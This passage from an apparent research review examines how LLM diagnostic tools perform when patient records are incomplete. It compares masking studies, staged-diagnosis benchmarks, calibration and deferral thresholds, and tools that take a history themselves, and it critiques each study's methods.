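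The losses reported for deleting a single category may be too low, because the averages may include cases where that category was already empty. The paper's case count lists all 170 MedQA cases under every category, including imaging and social history. But exam questions rarely contain all six categories, and the researchers note that some are empty in some cases. Deleting an empty category changes nothing, so including these cases would lower the average loss.

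No clinicians diagnosed the masked cases, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy came from missing facts and how much from the model's mistakes. MedClarify is a program that picks follow-up questions for an LLM. With up to ten questions to a simulated patient, it raised accuracy on the masked cases to about 43%, close to the score on complete cases. However, the simulated patient had the full case file and could report test results, much like the gatekeeper in Microsoft's benchmark. In one example, the program asked for the result of a cold agglutinin test, which checks the blood for certain antibodies. A patient who has just walked in usually hasn't had this test.

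*CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher kind of masking on 40 rare-disease cases. Clinicians ranked the clues in each case by how strongly each supported the diagnosis, then removed the strongest clue in one version and the two strongest in another. In the barest version, they removed or generalised the major clues, which could include the patient's age, the timing of the illness and findings specific to the disease. GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5%.

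This drop of more than 60 points is close to a worst case, because the clinicians chose the clues whose loss would reduce accuracy most. In a real record, useful and useless facts alike go missing. The complete version of each case also contained the name of the diagnosis. If the 95% comes from that version, part of the drop occurred because the answer was no longer in the text. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current frontier model would probably lose less accuracy.

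Two other findings will probably remain relevant after GPT-4o-mini is replaced. First, the model's writing stayed clear when its diagnoses were wrong. On the cases with the least information, experts scored its communication at 0.88 out of 1, while its diagnostic precision was 0.45. The prose therefore gives readers little warning that the model lacked information. Second, HuatuoGPT-o1, a smaller model trained for medicine, reached 92.5% accuracy when Ajmal and colleagues counted its best performance across the versions of a case, but it often failed to produce the same diagnoses from the longer texts, apparently because competing details interfered. Removing information can sometimes help a weak model, so accuracy doesn't always fall as more text is deleted.

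### Errors that build up across stages

In a masking experiment the researcher decides what is missing, whereas in a hospital it depends partly on earlier decisions, such as which tests to order. Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, tested LLMs under the hospital condition, using 188 difficult respiratory cases from real patients.

Each case runs in three stages:

1. The model reads the initial presentation, lists possible diagnoses and orders tests.
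2. A program releases the results of those tests and no others. The model revises its list and orders more.
3. The program releases later findings that are relevant to the model's current list and tests, and the model gives a final diagnosis.

If a model leaves a blood clot in the lung off its list of possible diagnoses at stage one, it probably won't order the scan that would show the clot. It then has no scan result at stage two to correct the list, and the findings released at stage three depend on that list. The omission can therefore leave the model short of evidence for the rest of the case.

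Cao and Chen tested how much the early steps matter by replacing the model's lists and test orders with those of specialists, first for stage one alone and then for stages one and two. The table gives final-diagnosis accuracy without images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Its own steps throughout | Specialists' steps at stage one | Specialists' steps at stages one and two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
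| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The jump from 0.36 to 0.88 for GPT-5.5 doesn't prove that bad early steps ruin the final diagnosis, because it has at least two possible causes. One is that the specialists' orders bring out the right test results, which is the effect Cao and Chen wanted to measure. Another is that the specialists wrote their second list after narrowing the possibilities with most of the evidence in hand, so the list may come close to giving the answer away. A fairer test would supply the specialists' test results without their list. Cao and Chen also describe the models as strong when they get complete information at the start, but the figures they cite are from the table, and none of its columns is a complete-information run.

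GPT-5.5 probably lost marks for adding wrong diagnoses beside the right ones, so its accuracy of 0.30 in the first column doesn't mean that it missed the disease in 70% of patients. Qwen2.5-14B, a small and older model, scored 0.56, although the two named nearly the same share of the correct diagnoses (0.62 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.64 for GPT-5.5). With images, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.31, but it scored 0.60 on the paper's other measure of the final diagnosis, which gives separate marks for the disease, how specific the answer is and whether it is complete.

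The paper has better evidence that the models themselves cause part of the loss. VeriDx is a checking program built from respiratory guidelines. For each disease on the model's list, it looks up which tests are needed and which similar diseases must be ruled out, then adds whatever the model left out. With the checker, GPT-5.5's score for planning tests rose from 0.24 to 0.64, and its graded score for the final diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.71. Both runs used the same patients and files, so the information behind that gain was already available, and the model had failed to ask for it or use it. Another LLM did the grading, and no doctors diagnosed the same cases for comparison, so the 11-point gain is a rough indication of how much of the loss was avoidable.

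### What "80% failure" means in the study of 21 models

The most widely reported result on incomplete information comes from Rao and colleagues, who tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They used vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette moves from the differential diagnosis through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment, with select-all-that-apply questions. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but all of them failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

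The main text of the paper is more cautious. It describes failure rates on differentials as "often exceeding 0.80", which doesn't mean every model failed that often. It gives no percentage for the final diagnosis, but reports that failure was lowest there and that models usually answered correctly. The percentages it does give, 81% to 90%, are for overall accuracy across all question types. News reports that mix these figures combine different measures.

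Rao and colleagues also defined "failure" strictly. They counted a question as failed unless the answer included every right option and left out every wrong one. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all eight right is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the model fails about 83% of such questions even though it judges four out of five options correctly. A final diagnosis is usually a single item, so the rule lowers the model's score much less there.

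The paper's own summary score shows that the models did better on differentials than the failure rate suggests. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on the five types of question as five spokes, joined the ends, and divided the area of the shape by the area for a perfect model. With accuracies a₁ to a₅ around the circle, this works out as:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

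A model with 20% accuracy on differentials and perfect accuracy on everything else would score (3 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.68. Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires at least 45% on differentials even with perfect marks elsewhere. The accuracy figures must therefore include partial credit that the failure rates don't. In the statistical model that Rao and colleagues fitted to individual questions, differentials scored 21 points below final diagnoses, which is a real weakness but far smaller than the gap between 90% success and 80% failure.

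The 21 points cannot all be attributed to missing information either, because the task also changes between the stages. Listing everything that could explain a set of symptoms is different work from naming one disease. To isolate the effect of information, researchers would have to ask the same question at each stage.

The failure rate doesn't show what kind of mistake the models made, either, because under an exact-match rule a list fails whether it is too short or too long. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Cao and Chen saw nearly the opposite. Their models made lists that were too long and didn't shorten them when new evidence arrived.

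The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the models' scores. According to Mass General Brigham, they also gave every model the next batch of information even after a wrong differential. This raised scores, because a model that overlooked a disease at the start still received the result that pointed to it, so early mistakes did little damage to the final diagnosis. The VeriDx rule is the reverse, which may be one reason the two studies' final-diagnosis figures differ so much.

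### Emergency patients at three points in the visit

In their Boston emergency study, Brodeur and colleagues asked the physicians and the model the same question at each stage. The table shows how often a list of up to five diagnoses included the correct one or one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
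| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Difference between admission and triage | 14.5 points | 23.6 points | 19.7 points |

o1's accuracy was 14.5 points lower at triage than at admission, while the two physicians' accuracy was about 20 and 24 points lower. If the physicians' drop is a fair measure of the effect of missing information, that effect explains all of o1's drop, and there is no sign of an extra loss from the tool. This is the most useful result of the group for this report because it is the only one that compares the model with humans on the same incomplete records.

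The two physicians may not be entirely representative, though, because both were internal medicine specialists, who usually see patients at admission rather than at triage. Emergency physicians might have lost less accuracy. The sample of 76 patients is also too small to put much weight on a difference of five or ten points between drops in accuracy.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 79 patients, reports that the triage record held the nurse's note, vital signs, urgency level and a presumptive diagnosis. Later records included the treating doctors' reasoning and, by admission, their assessment and plan. Some of the improvement from triage to admission must therefore come from the doctors' conclusions already in the record. A tool given only the raw findings might improve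 less, and one without the nurse's presumptive diagnosis might be less accurate at triage.

All the patients were ill enough to be admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care, so the study, like Microsoft's journal cases, can't measure false alarms among people with minor complaints.

The Boston team also used the same scale on 70 finished cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and o1-preview listed the right diagnosis or something very close in 88.6% of them. That is 21.5 points above o1's score at triage and seven points above its score at admission. The 14.5-point gap between triage and admission is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to missing information, because it compares the same group of patients. The comparison with the journal cases involves slightly different models and rarer, harder cases, which should lower the score. The lists for the journal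 cases were also sometimes longer, with seven or eight diagnoses in the published examples, which gives more chances to include the right one.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In the same month, one group reported that LLMs usually fail at the start of a case, and another reported that an LLM outperformed physicians at that stage. Differences in their methods explain much of the conflict.

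| | Rao and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 29 teaching vignettes | 76 emergency patients |
| Task at the start | Choose every condition that belongs on the list | Write up to five possible diagnoses |
| Counted as correct | The choice matches the answer key exactly | One item is the final diagnosis or very close |
| Doctors for comparison | None | Two, with the same records |
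| Early result | Failure often above 80% | 67.1% correct at triage |

Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain, and the answer key lists a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta, inflammation around the heart and a spasm of the gullet. A model lists all of them except the inflammation, and the patient turns out to have a clot. The model fails under Rao's rule because it missed one diagnosis in the key, but succeeds under Brodeur's because it included the correct one. The same set of answers could therefore produce a high failure rate in Rao's study and a good score in Brodeur's.

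Rao and colleagues say they didn't design their study to compare models with clinicians, and nobody knows how often doctors would match the MSD Manual's answer keys exactly. If doctors also failed most of the differential questions, the models' 80% failure rate would mainly reflect the difficulty of the test.

Both measures are useful, but for different decisions. The Boston study measured whether the right diagnosis was on the list, which is what a doctor wants from a second opinion. A doctor deciding what to rule out before sending someone home also needs the list to include the dangerous alternatives, and a list can contain the right answer but omit some of those. Brodeur and colleagues tested this in a small set of 18 teaching cases, giving o1-preview only the triage presentation. The median share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses on its lists was 92%, but in a quarter of the cases the share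 was 62% or lower. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. On this evidence, the model is about as good as doctors at listing dangerous diagnoses early, without the clear lead it had at finding the final diagnosis.

### Putting real figures into the formula

The Boston results give accuracy at three levels of information, so they can be used in the formula at the start of this section. Suppose a hospital plans to run o1 at triage for half its patients, after the emergency physician's assessment for 30%, and at admission for 20%. Its expected accuracy is 0.5 × 67.1 + 0.3 × 72.4 + 0.2 × 81.6, or about 71.6%. If the hospital relied only on the journal cases, it would expect 88.6%.

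The estimate is still crude. It assumes that the hospital's patients and notes resemble Boston's and that everyone at triage is missing the same information. But one patient may have a daughter who knows the medication list, while another may be unable to speak. A hospital can use its own records to count how often each gap occurs. Measuring accuracy for each gap is harder because it requires patients who arrived with that gap and whose diagnosis was later confirmed. Researchers who require complete records exclude those patients.

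## When a model answers instead of asking or deferring

A diagnostic tool with an incomplete record can name a diagnosis anyway, ask for more information, or defer the case to a clinician. Masking experiments show that models are much less accurate on incomplete records. This lower accuracy harms fewer patients if the tool asks or defers when too much information is missing.

### The threshold for deciding

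Suppose a deferral costs 1 unit, for the clinician's time and the delay, and a wrong diagnosis costs 5. Deciding is cheaper than deferring when

chance of error × cost of an error < cost of deferral

Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives the threshold:

chance of error < cost of deferral ÷ cost of an error

The ratio of the loss from deferring to the loss from a wrong decision is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, so the tool should decide only when it is at least 80% sure. The expected loss from deciding is 0.5 units when the tool is 90% sure and 2 units when it is 60% sure, compared with 1 unit for deferring.

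Deferral carries a larger penalty if the clinician also makes mistakes. A clinician who works from the same incomplete record and is wrong 10% of the time adds 0.5 units, which raises the penalty for deferral to 1.5 and the ratio to 0.3. The tool can then answer when it is at least 70% sure.

Asking is worthwhile when the answer is likely to change what the tool does next. Suppose the tool's confidence in its diagnosis is 70%, and a question with a penalty of 0.1 units is equally likely to raise that to 96% or lower it to 44%. If confidence rises, the tool decides, with an expected penalty of 0.2 units. If it falls, the tool defers, with a penalty of 1. These average 0.6, so the total expected penalty for asking is 0.7, compared with 1 for deferring immediately.

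A single ratio also gives all mistakes the same weight. Calling a migraine a tension headache does little harm, but a patient sent home with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) may die. If that mistake is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent appointment, the tool should send a patient home only when the chance of a bleed is below 1 in 1,000, so being 95% sure of migraine isn't enough.

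### Confidence that stays high when data are missing

The rule works only if the tool's stated confidence falls as data go missing. Suppose a tool is used on 80 patients with complete records, where it is right 90% of the time, and 20 with thin records, where it is right 50% of the time. It diagnoses 82 of the 100 correctly. If it reports 82% confidence in every diagnosis, it is well calibrated overall, but it also clears the 80% threshold for every patient. It therefore diagnoses all 20 patients with thin records and gets ten wrong, for a penalty of 50 units, whereas deferring on those patients would have carried a penalty of 20.

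In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) add a second requirement to calibration. When the evidence in a case changes, a model's confidence should change by as much as its chance of answering correctly. They prove that the squared error of a model's confidence has two parts, one for each case's average and one for the changes between versions of the same case. An ordinary calibration check can miss the second part entirely.

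The evidence on whether LLMs meet this requirement is mixed. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in 45 synthetic vignettes. With moderately strong evidence for Alzheimer's, the model's mean confidence was 85% when the vignette was clear and 69% when key information was missing, while its accuracy was 100% and 78%, so it was, if anything, too cautious. It was overconfident when the evidence conflicted, with 73% confidence and 44% accuracy. Each figure comes from only three vignettes under three prompts.

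Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 500 medical exam questions. When they added warnings that clinical details might be missing, GPT-5's mean confidence fell only from 80.9% with no warning to 79.8% with the strongest. But they did not remove any details from the questions, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, so its steady confidence was appropriate in this test.

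Their other test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option for only 19.2% of questions, and GPT-4o for 38.2%. Yet GPT-5's mean confidence fell to 69%, and only 18.6% of its answers were both wrong and above 80% confidence. Deferring whenever confidence was 80% or lower would have stopped about three-quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers, but under a third of GPT-4o's. For GPT-5, stated confidence was a better guide to when it should defer than its choice of whether to abstain. The test only roughly represents an incomplete patient record, because the facts in each question were still complete.

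### Reading "not mentioned" as "absent"

A record may not mention a symptom because nobody asked about it, because the patient forgot it, or because the doctor asked, heard "no" and didn't write it down. Only the last means the symptom was absent. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a general test of this kind of reasoning, instructs models to answer "no" only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. For example, a complete list of a patient's prescriptions that doesn't include a blood thinner is good evidence that no doctor prescribed one, but a triage note that doesn't mention blood thinners is not.

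*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 16 clinical scoring systems, where simple arithmetic shows whether the missing items matter. One example is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke counts for two points, and heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over count for one each. Two points or more means high risk. A 65-year-old man with a previous stroke is therefore at high risk whatever else the record omits. If the record gave only his age, his score could be anything from 0 to 5, and the right answer would be "unable to determine". In general, the available items are enough if the lowest possible score reaches the threshold or the highest possible score is below it.

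The researchers tested each model only on scoring systems it could explain correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt and, after the arrow, with a prompt that told the model to reason step by step and choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

| Model | Nothing missing | Items missing, answer still certain | Items missing, answer uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93 → 96 | 85 → 85 | 11 → 57 |
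| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 43 → 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 → 100 | 93 → 93 | 57 → 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 → 100 | 81 → 62 | 64 → 86 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a firm answer to nearly nine in ten of the questions that had no firm answer. Watanabe and colleagues also examined 125 wrong answers that came with written reasoning, and in 102 of them the model had filled in plausible values for the missing items.

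In one case, a 46-year-old man has acute pancreatitis, which would count as severe if he scored at least three points on an eight-item scale. His record covers four items, none of which scores a point, and omits the four blood values needed for the rest. Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing values, reasoned that three of the four would have to be abnormal for the pancreatitis to be severe, and answered that it was not severe. The benchmark marks this as wrong because the score could be as high as 4. The answer may well be a reasonable guess, but the missing values come from routine blood tests, and asking for them is a small burden compared with the harm of overlooking severe pancreatitis.

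In Watanabe and colleagues' table, six of the eight models improved on the uncertain cases when given the cautious prompt, and did at least as well on the cases that were still certain. The other two, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, lost accuracy on the certain cases. These results give weaker support than the paper suggests for its conclusion that making models more cautious inevitably makes them abstain when they could have answered, although with about 30 cases per cell, small losses could have gone unnoticed. For GPT-5.2, step-by-step reasoning alone accounted for the whole gain. Asking the models to check their own answers did not help.

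### A thousand simulated headache patients

Unlike a scoring system with fixed items, a patient's story can omit almost anything. In a March 2026 medRxiv preprint, *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott tested LLMs on headache because diagnosing it depends mainly on what the patient reports.

For each simulated patient, a program picked one of 33 headache and facial pain diagnoses, generated symptoms that met the official criteria for it, and filled in the other details at random. A simulated doctor asked scripted questions, and an LLM wrote the patient's replies from those facts. Patients varied in wordiness, memory, command of English and four other traits. The program also randomly assigned each patient a history that was 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% complete. At 20%, the doctor covered about eight of 40 clinical features.

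GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini then read each transcript and answered seven questions about diagnosis, tests, drugs and follow-up. With the full history, GPT-5.2's differential diagnosis included the right condition for 97.5% of patients, and GPT-5-mini's for 84.9%. With 20% of the history, both models still listed migraine for every patient who had it, but they listed subarachnoid haemorrhage and meningitis for at most half of the patients who had them.

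| | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said it was "inappropriate to decide" on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Mean number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Emergencies sent to routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

With four-fifths of the history missing, GPT-5.2 still gave a definite yes or no to 86% of the questions about scans and lumbar punctures, and its differential did not widen. GPT-5-mini recommended codeine, an opioid that doctors generally avoid for headache, more than twice as often (21.7%, up from 9.5%). The models also had to estimate the likelihood of each diagnosis, but the main results don't report whether those estimates fell, so it is unclear whether the models became less confident.

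The triage result is the most worrying. The emergencies included meningitis, brain tumours and giant cell arteritis, which can cause blindness. The percentages correspond to about 42 patients at each level of information, so GPT-5.2 under-triaged roughly 3 with the full history and 18 with a fifth of it. It also under-triaged 23.5% of female emergency patients and 7.3% of male ones.

The evidence is much weaker for the abstract's most striking claim, that with incomplete transcripts the models advised against 100% of lumbar punctures in cases of subarachnoid haemorrhage. A lumbar puncture draws fluid from the lower spine and can reveal a bleed that a scan has missed. Doctors typically want one when the headache began between 12 hours and 14 days earlier. GPT-5.2 advised against it for 12.5% of patients in that window and GPT-5-mini for 18.8%, consistent with 2 and 3 patients out of 16. The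 100% figure applies only to those patients for whom the models had 40% of the history or less. If the overall figures cover all levels of information, there can be no more than two such patients.

Missing information doesn't explain every refusal. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is raised pressure around the brain with no visible cause, and lumbar puncture is the standard test for it. Neither model recommended the test for patients with signs of raised pressure, even though both were good at naming the condition.

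#### How far the simulation can be trusted

The format of the questions may have produced some of these errors. A doctor who suspects a bleed will often order a CT scan first, then a lumbar puncture if the scan is clear. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "inappropriate to decide" about each test separately, so a "no" to the lumbar puncture could have meant "not yet". The triage question had no option to defer, and the models could not ask the patient anything in any of the questions. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) found that a model's free-text answers sometimes set out what to do for each possible value of a missing blood pressure reading. That deferral is lost when such an answer has to be scored as a single letter.

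The transcripts may also have been misleadingly reassuring. Every transcript, including those of patients with meningitis or a brain tumour, ended with a statement that the neurological examination was normal. The short ones also read like finished consultations. If the doctor had not asked whether the pain came on suddenly, a model could reasonably treat that as evidence that the doctor did not suspect a bleed.

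The mix of patients was also artificial. Seven of the 33 diagnoses were emergencies, so about one patient in five had one, a far higher share than among people who ask a chatbot about a headache. A model that treats a vague headache as probably harmless will be right more often in real life than it was here. That doesn't make routine follow-up safe, because the decision depends on how bad a missed emergency would be as well as how likely it is. If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as booking an unneeded urgent appointment, a 2% chance of an emergency is enough to justify the appointment.

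No doctors worked through the same transcripts. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that clinicians who face a sparse history widen the differential, investigate more readily and ask for what is missing. Auger and Scott say much the same. Doctors are trained to do this, but neither team measured how often they do. Both teams attribute the models' tendency to answer instead of asking to their training, which rewards probable text and gives no special weight to dangerous possibilities. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it.

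### Letting newer models ask

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (October 2026), Yang and Wu gave models the option that the headache study lacked. They presented 50 synthetic cases covering 49 conditions, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, for a total of 200 records. For each record, the model chose a diagnosis from a fixed list, asked for more information, or deferred to a clinician. Yang and Wu didn't tell the models how much evidence was missing. A model that asked could pick one item from the hidden evidence, and then had to decide or defer.

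| First choice, all 200 records | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the three models disagreed on 137 of the 200 records. Gemini almost never deferred, while Qwen still asked for more information on half of the complete records, which had nothing left to reveal. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because the researchers switched GPT's reasoning off and left the other two models at their defaults.

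This study doesn't show how often each choice was right, because the cases come with a correct diagnosis but no label for whether a model should have decided, asked or deferred on a given record. Yang and Wu report diagnostic accuracy only for Qwen, which they also ran with just two options, decide or abstain.

| Qwen's final outcome | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 52.5% | 39.0% |
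| Wrong diagnosis | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| No diagnosis | 31.5% | 46.0% |

Giving Qwen the option to ask questions made it diagnose fewer patients but did not make its diagnoses more reliable. They were right 77% of the time without that option and 72% with it. The questions Qwen picked were not clearly better than random ones. In the 81 comparisons where its question differed from the random one, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times.

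Using the costs from the start of this section, 5 units for a wrong diagnosis and 1 for each patient left undiagnosed, Qwen averages 1.12 units per patient with two options and 1.21 with three, excluding the cost of its questions. Sending every patient to a clinician would average 1 unit. Qwen did worse because fewer than 80% of its diagnoses were correct in each version. To do better, it would have to be more selective about when it diagnoses, or work in a setting where errors cost less relative to a clinician's time.

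### Making models defer when they should

The simplest change is to give the model an explicit option to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that this led to safer abstention on multiple-choice medical questions, while larger models and more advanced prompting brought little improvement. But the headache study offered such an option for every test, and GPT-5.2 still seldom used it.

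Another approach identifies what information is missing. The MedConf method in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) has the LLM make a preliminary diagnosis, retrieves a description of that disease's usual symptoms, and labels each symptom as supported by what the patient said, contradicted by it, or missing. The method bases its confidence estimate on these labels, which distinguish a symptom nobody asked about from one the patient denied.

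Li and colleagues train the confidence itself. Their method, SuffiCE, works as follows:

1. It makes several versions of each case, all with the history but with different combinations of examination, imaging and other test results.
2. The model answers each version several times, and the share of correct answers becomes the target for that version.
3. Before giving any diagnosis, the model chooses between answering now and seeking more information. Training adjusts the probability it assigns to answering until it matches the target.

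The researchers tested SuffiCE on real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, among other data. For Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome fell from 0.219 to 0.105. Rescaling the original confidence lowered it to 0.124, so most of that gain didn't need the new training. Training helped most by changing which records got the higher confidence, which rescaling can't do. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the untrained model was more confident in the correct one about 69% of the time, compared with about 84% for the trained model. When models answered only above a confidence threshold, SuffiCE produced fewer wrong answers than any method the researchers compared it with.

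That result comes from a test in which the model chose among four diseases and always had the patient's history. A patient who arrives alone and confused may be unable to give a history, and SuffiCE's training on the clinical cases included no records without one. A hospital would also have to repeat the training when it changed models, because a record that is sufficient for one model may not be for another.

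## When the tool has to take the history itself

A tool that questions patients can fail in two ways. It may never obtain the fact that decides the diagnosis, or it may obtain the fact and misread it. Tests on finished case records can only detect misreading, because the record already contains the facts. In a real consultation, accuracy depends on both:

accuracy = (share of patients whose decisive fact the tool obtains × accuracy on those patients) + (share whose fact it misses × accuracy on those patients)

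Suppose a tool obtains the decisive fact for 60% of patients. It diagnoses 80% of those patients correctly but only 20% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 56%. If it interpreted the fact better and raised the 80% to 90%, overall accuracy would rise to 62%. If it instead asked better questions and obtained the fact for 90% of patients, overall accuracy would rise to 74%.

### Choosing the next question

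A good question is one whose answer is likely to narrow the list of possible diagnoses. Information theory measures the uncertainty in such a list in bits:

uncertainty = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability of one diagnosis. Two equally likely diagnoses make 1 bit of uncertainty, four make 2 bits, and a certain diagnosis makes 0. The expected information gain of a yes-or-no question is the uncertainty it should remove on average:

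gain = uncertainty now − (chance of yes × uncertainty after yes + chance of no × uncertainty after no)

Suppose a patient's chest pain has four equally likely causes: a heart attack, a spasm of the gullet, a clot in the lung and pneumonia. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that breathing in always makes the pain worse if the cause is a clot or pneumonia, and never does otherwise. Assume also that pneumonia always produces green phlegm and that none of the other causes do.

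| Question | After yes | After no | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hurt more when you breathe in? | 2 causes left, 1 bit | 2 causes left, 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Are you coughing up green phlegm? | 1 cause left, 0 bits | 3 causes left, 1.58 bits | 0.81 bits |

The tool should ask about breathing first. A "yes" to the phlegm question would settle the diagnosis, but the answer is "no" three times out of four.

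Information gain does not measure how dangerous each disease is. If a headache patient has a 2% chance of a bleed around the brain, even a question that settled whether there was a bleed would gain only 0.14 bits. A tool that ranked questions by gain alone might ask that question last.

MedClarify, the program that Wong and colleagues tested on masked cases, chooses each question in four steps:

1. An LLM lists five possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each.
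2. It writes questions that could count against the leading diagnosis and in favour of one of the others, plus one question about diseases not on the list.
3. For each question, it diagnoses the patient twice more, once assuming the answer is yes and once assuming it is no. The program scores the question from the two resulting lists.
4. The program asks the highest-scoring question and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, which raises the diagnoses that made the answer more likely.

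The tool stops after ten questions, or earlier if one diagnosis is far enough ahead. Information gain makes up half of each question's score. The other half favors questions whose two answers lead to very different kinds of disease, and questions that keep several diagnoses under consideration.

MedClarify simplifies the gain formula by giving "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, however likely they are. In the chest pain example, this would raise the gain of the phlegm question to 1.21 bits and put it ahead of the breathing question. The simplification favours questions with an unlikely but informative answer, although the other parts of the score may offset this.

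MedClarify's questions raised accuracy on the most heavily masked cases by 26.9 points, but an LLM that asked ordinary follow-up questions, without any scoring, achieved about 21 of those points. MedClarify's method therefore added 5.7 points, which includes the effects of both its choice of questions and its Bayesian updating. With GPT-5.1 in place of Llama-3.3-70B, the advantage on one of the three case sets was only 2.3 points. The method improved calibration more, cutting the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 37 points to 16.

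### Rebuilding a case by asking

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) measured how having to gather information affects a model's diagnostic accuracy. Their test set, MIMIC-CDM, contains 2,400 hospital patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. When open models based on Llama 2 had to request the examination, blood tests and scans themselves, their accuracy was 11 to 13 percentage points lower than when they received everything at once. Even with all the information, they diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors, misread laboratory results and changed their diagnoses when the same facts came in a different order.

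Those models are long out of date. MIRA, which uses a later model, ordered its own tests and outscored physicians on records from the same research database. Models now interpret findings much better, but they are still less accurate when they have to gather the findings themselves.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then has up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and request examinations or tests before it must name a diagnosis. The simulated patient answers briefly and volunteers nothing. A second program returns only results that the original doctors recorded, and reports any other test as unavailable. For comparison, each model also diagnosed every case from the patient's full story and all the results.

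| Model | Complete case | Own questions | Loss | GLM's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 points | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 points | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 points | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 points | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 points | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 points | 45.9% |
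| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 points | 44.9% |

GPT-6 Luna ranked first of the seven models on complete cases but third when it had to take the history itself. The percentages include partially correct answers, which name the right kind of disease but not the exact one. Without those, GLM's score falls from 54.4% to 36.6%. Most of the seven are small or low-cost models, so larger ones may do better.

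To separate the effect of asking questions from that of interpreting the answers, Ravenda and colleagues had the other six models diagnose the patients from transcripts of GLM's encounters, with GLM's diagnoses removed (last column). All six improved. The three weakest recovered between 65% and 71% of the accuracy they had lost, which suggests that poor questions were their main problem. However, the transcripts included GLM's written readings of scans and other images, so the other models also received some of its interpretation.

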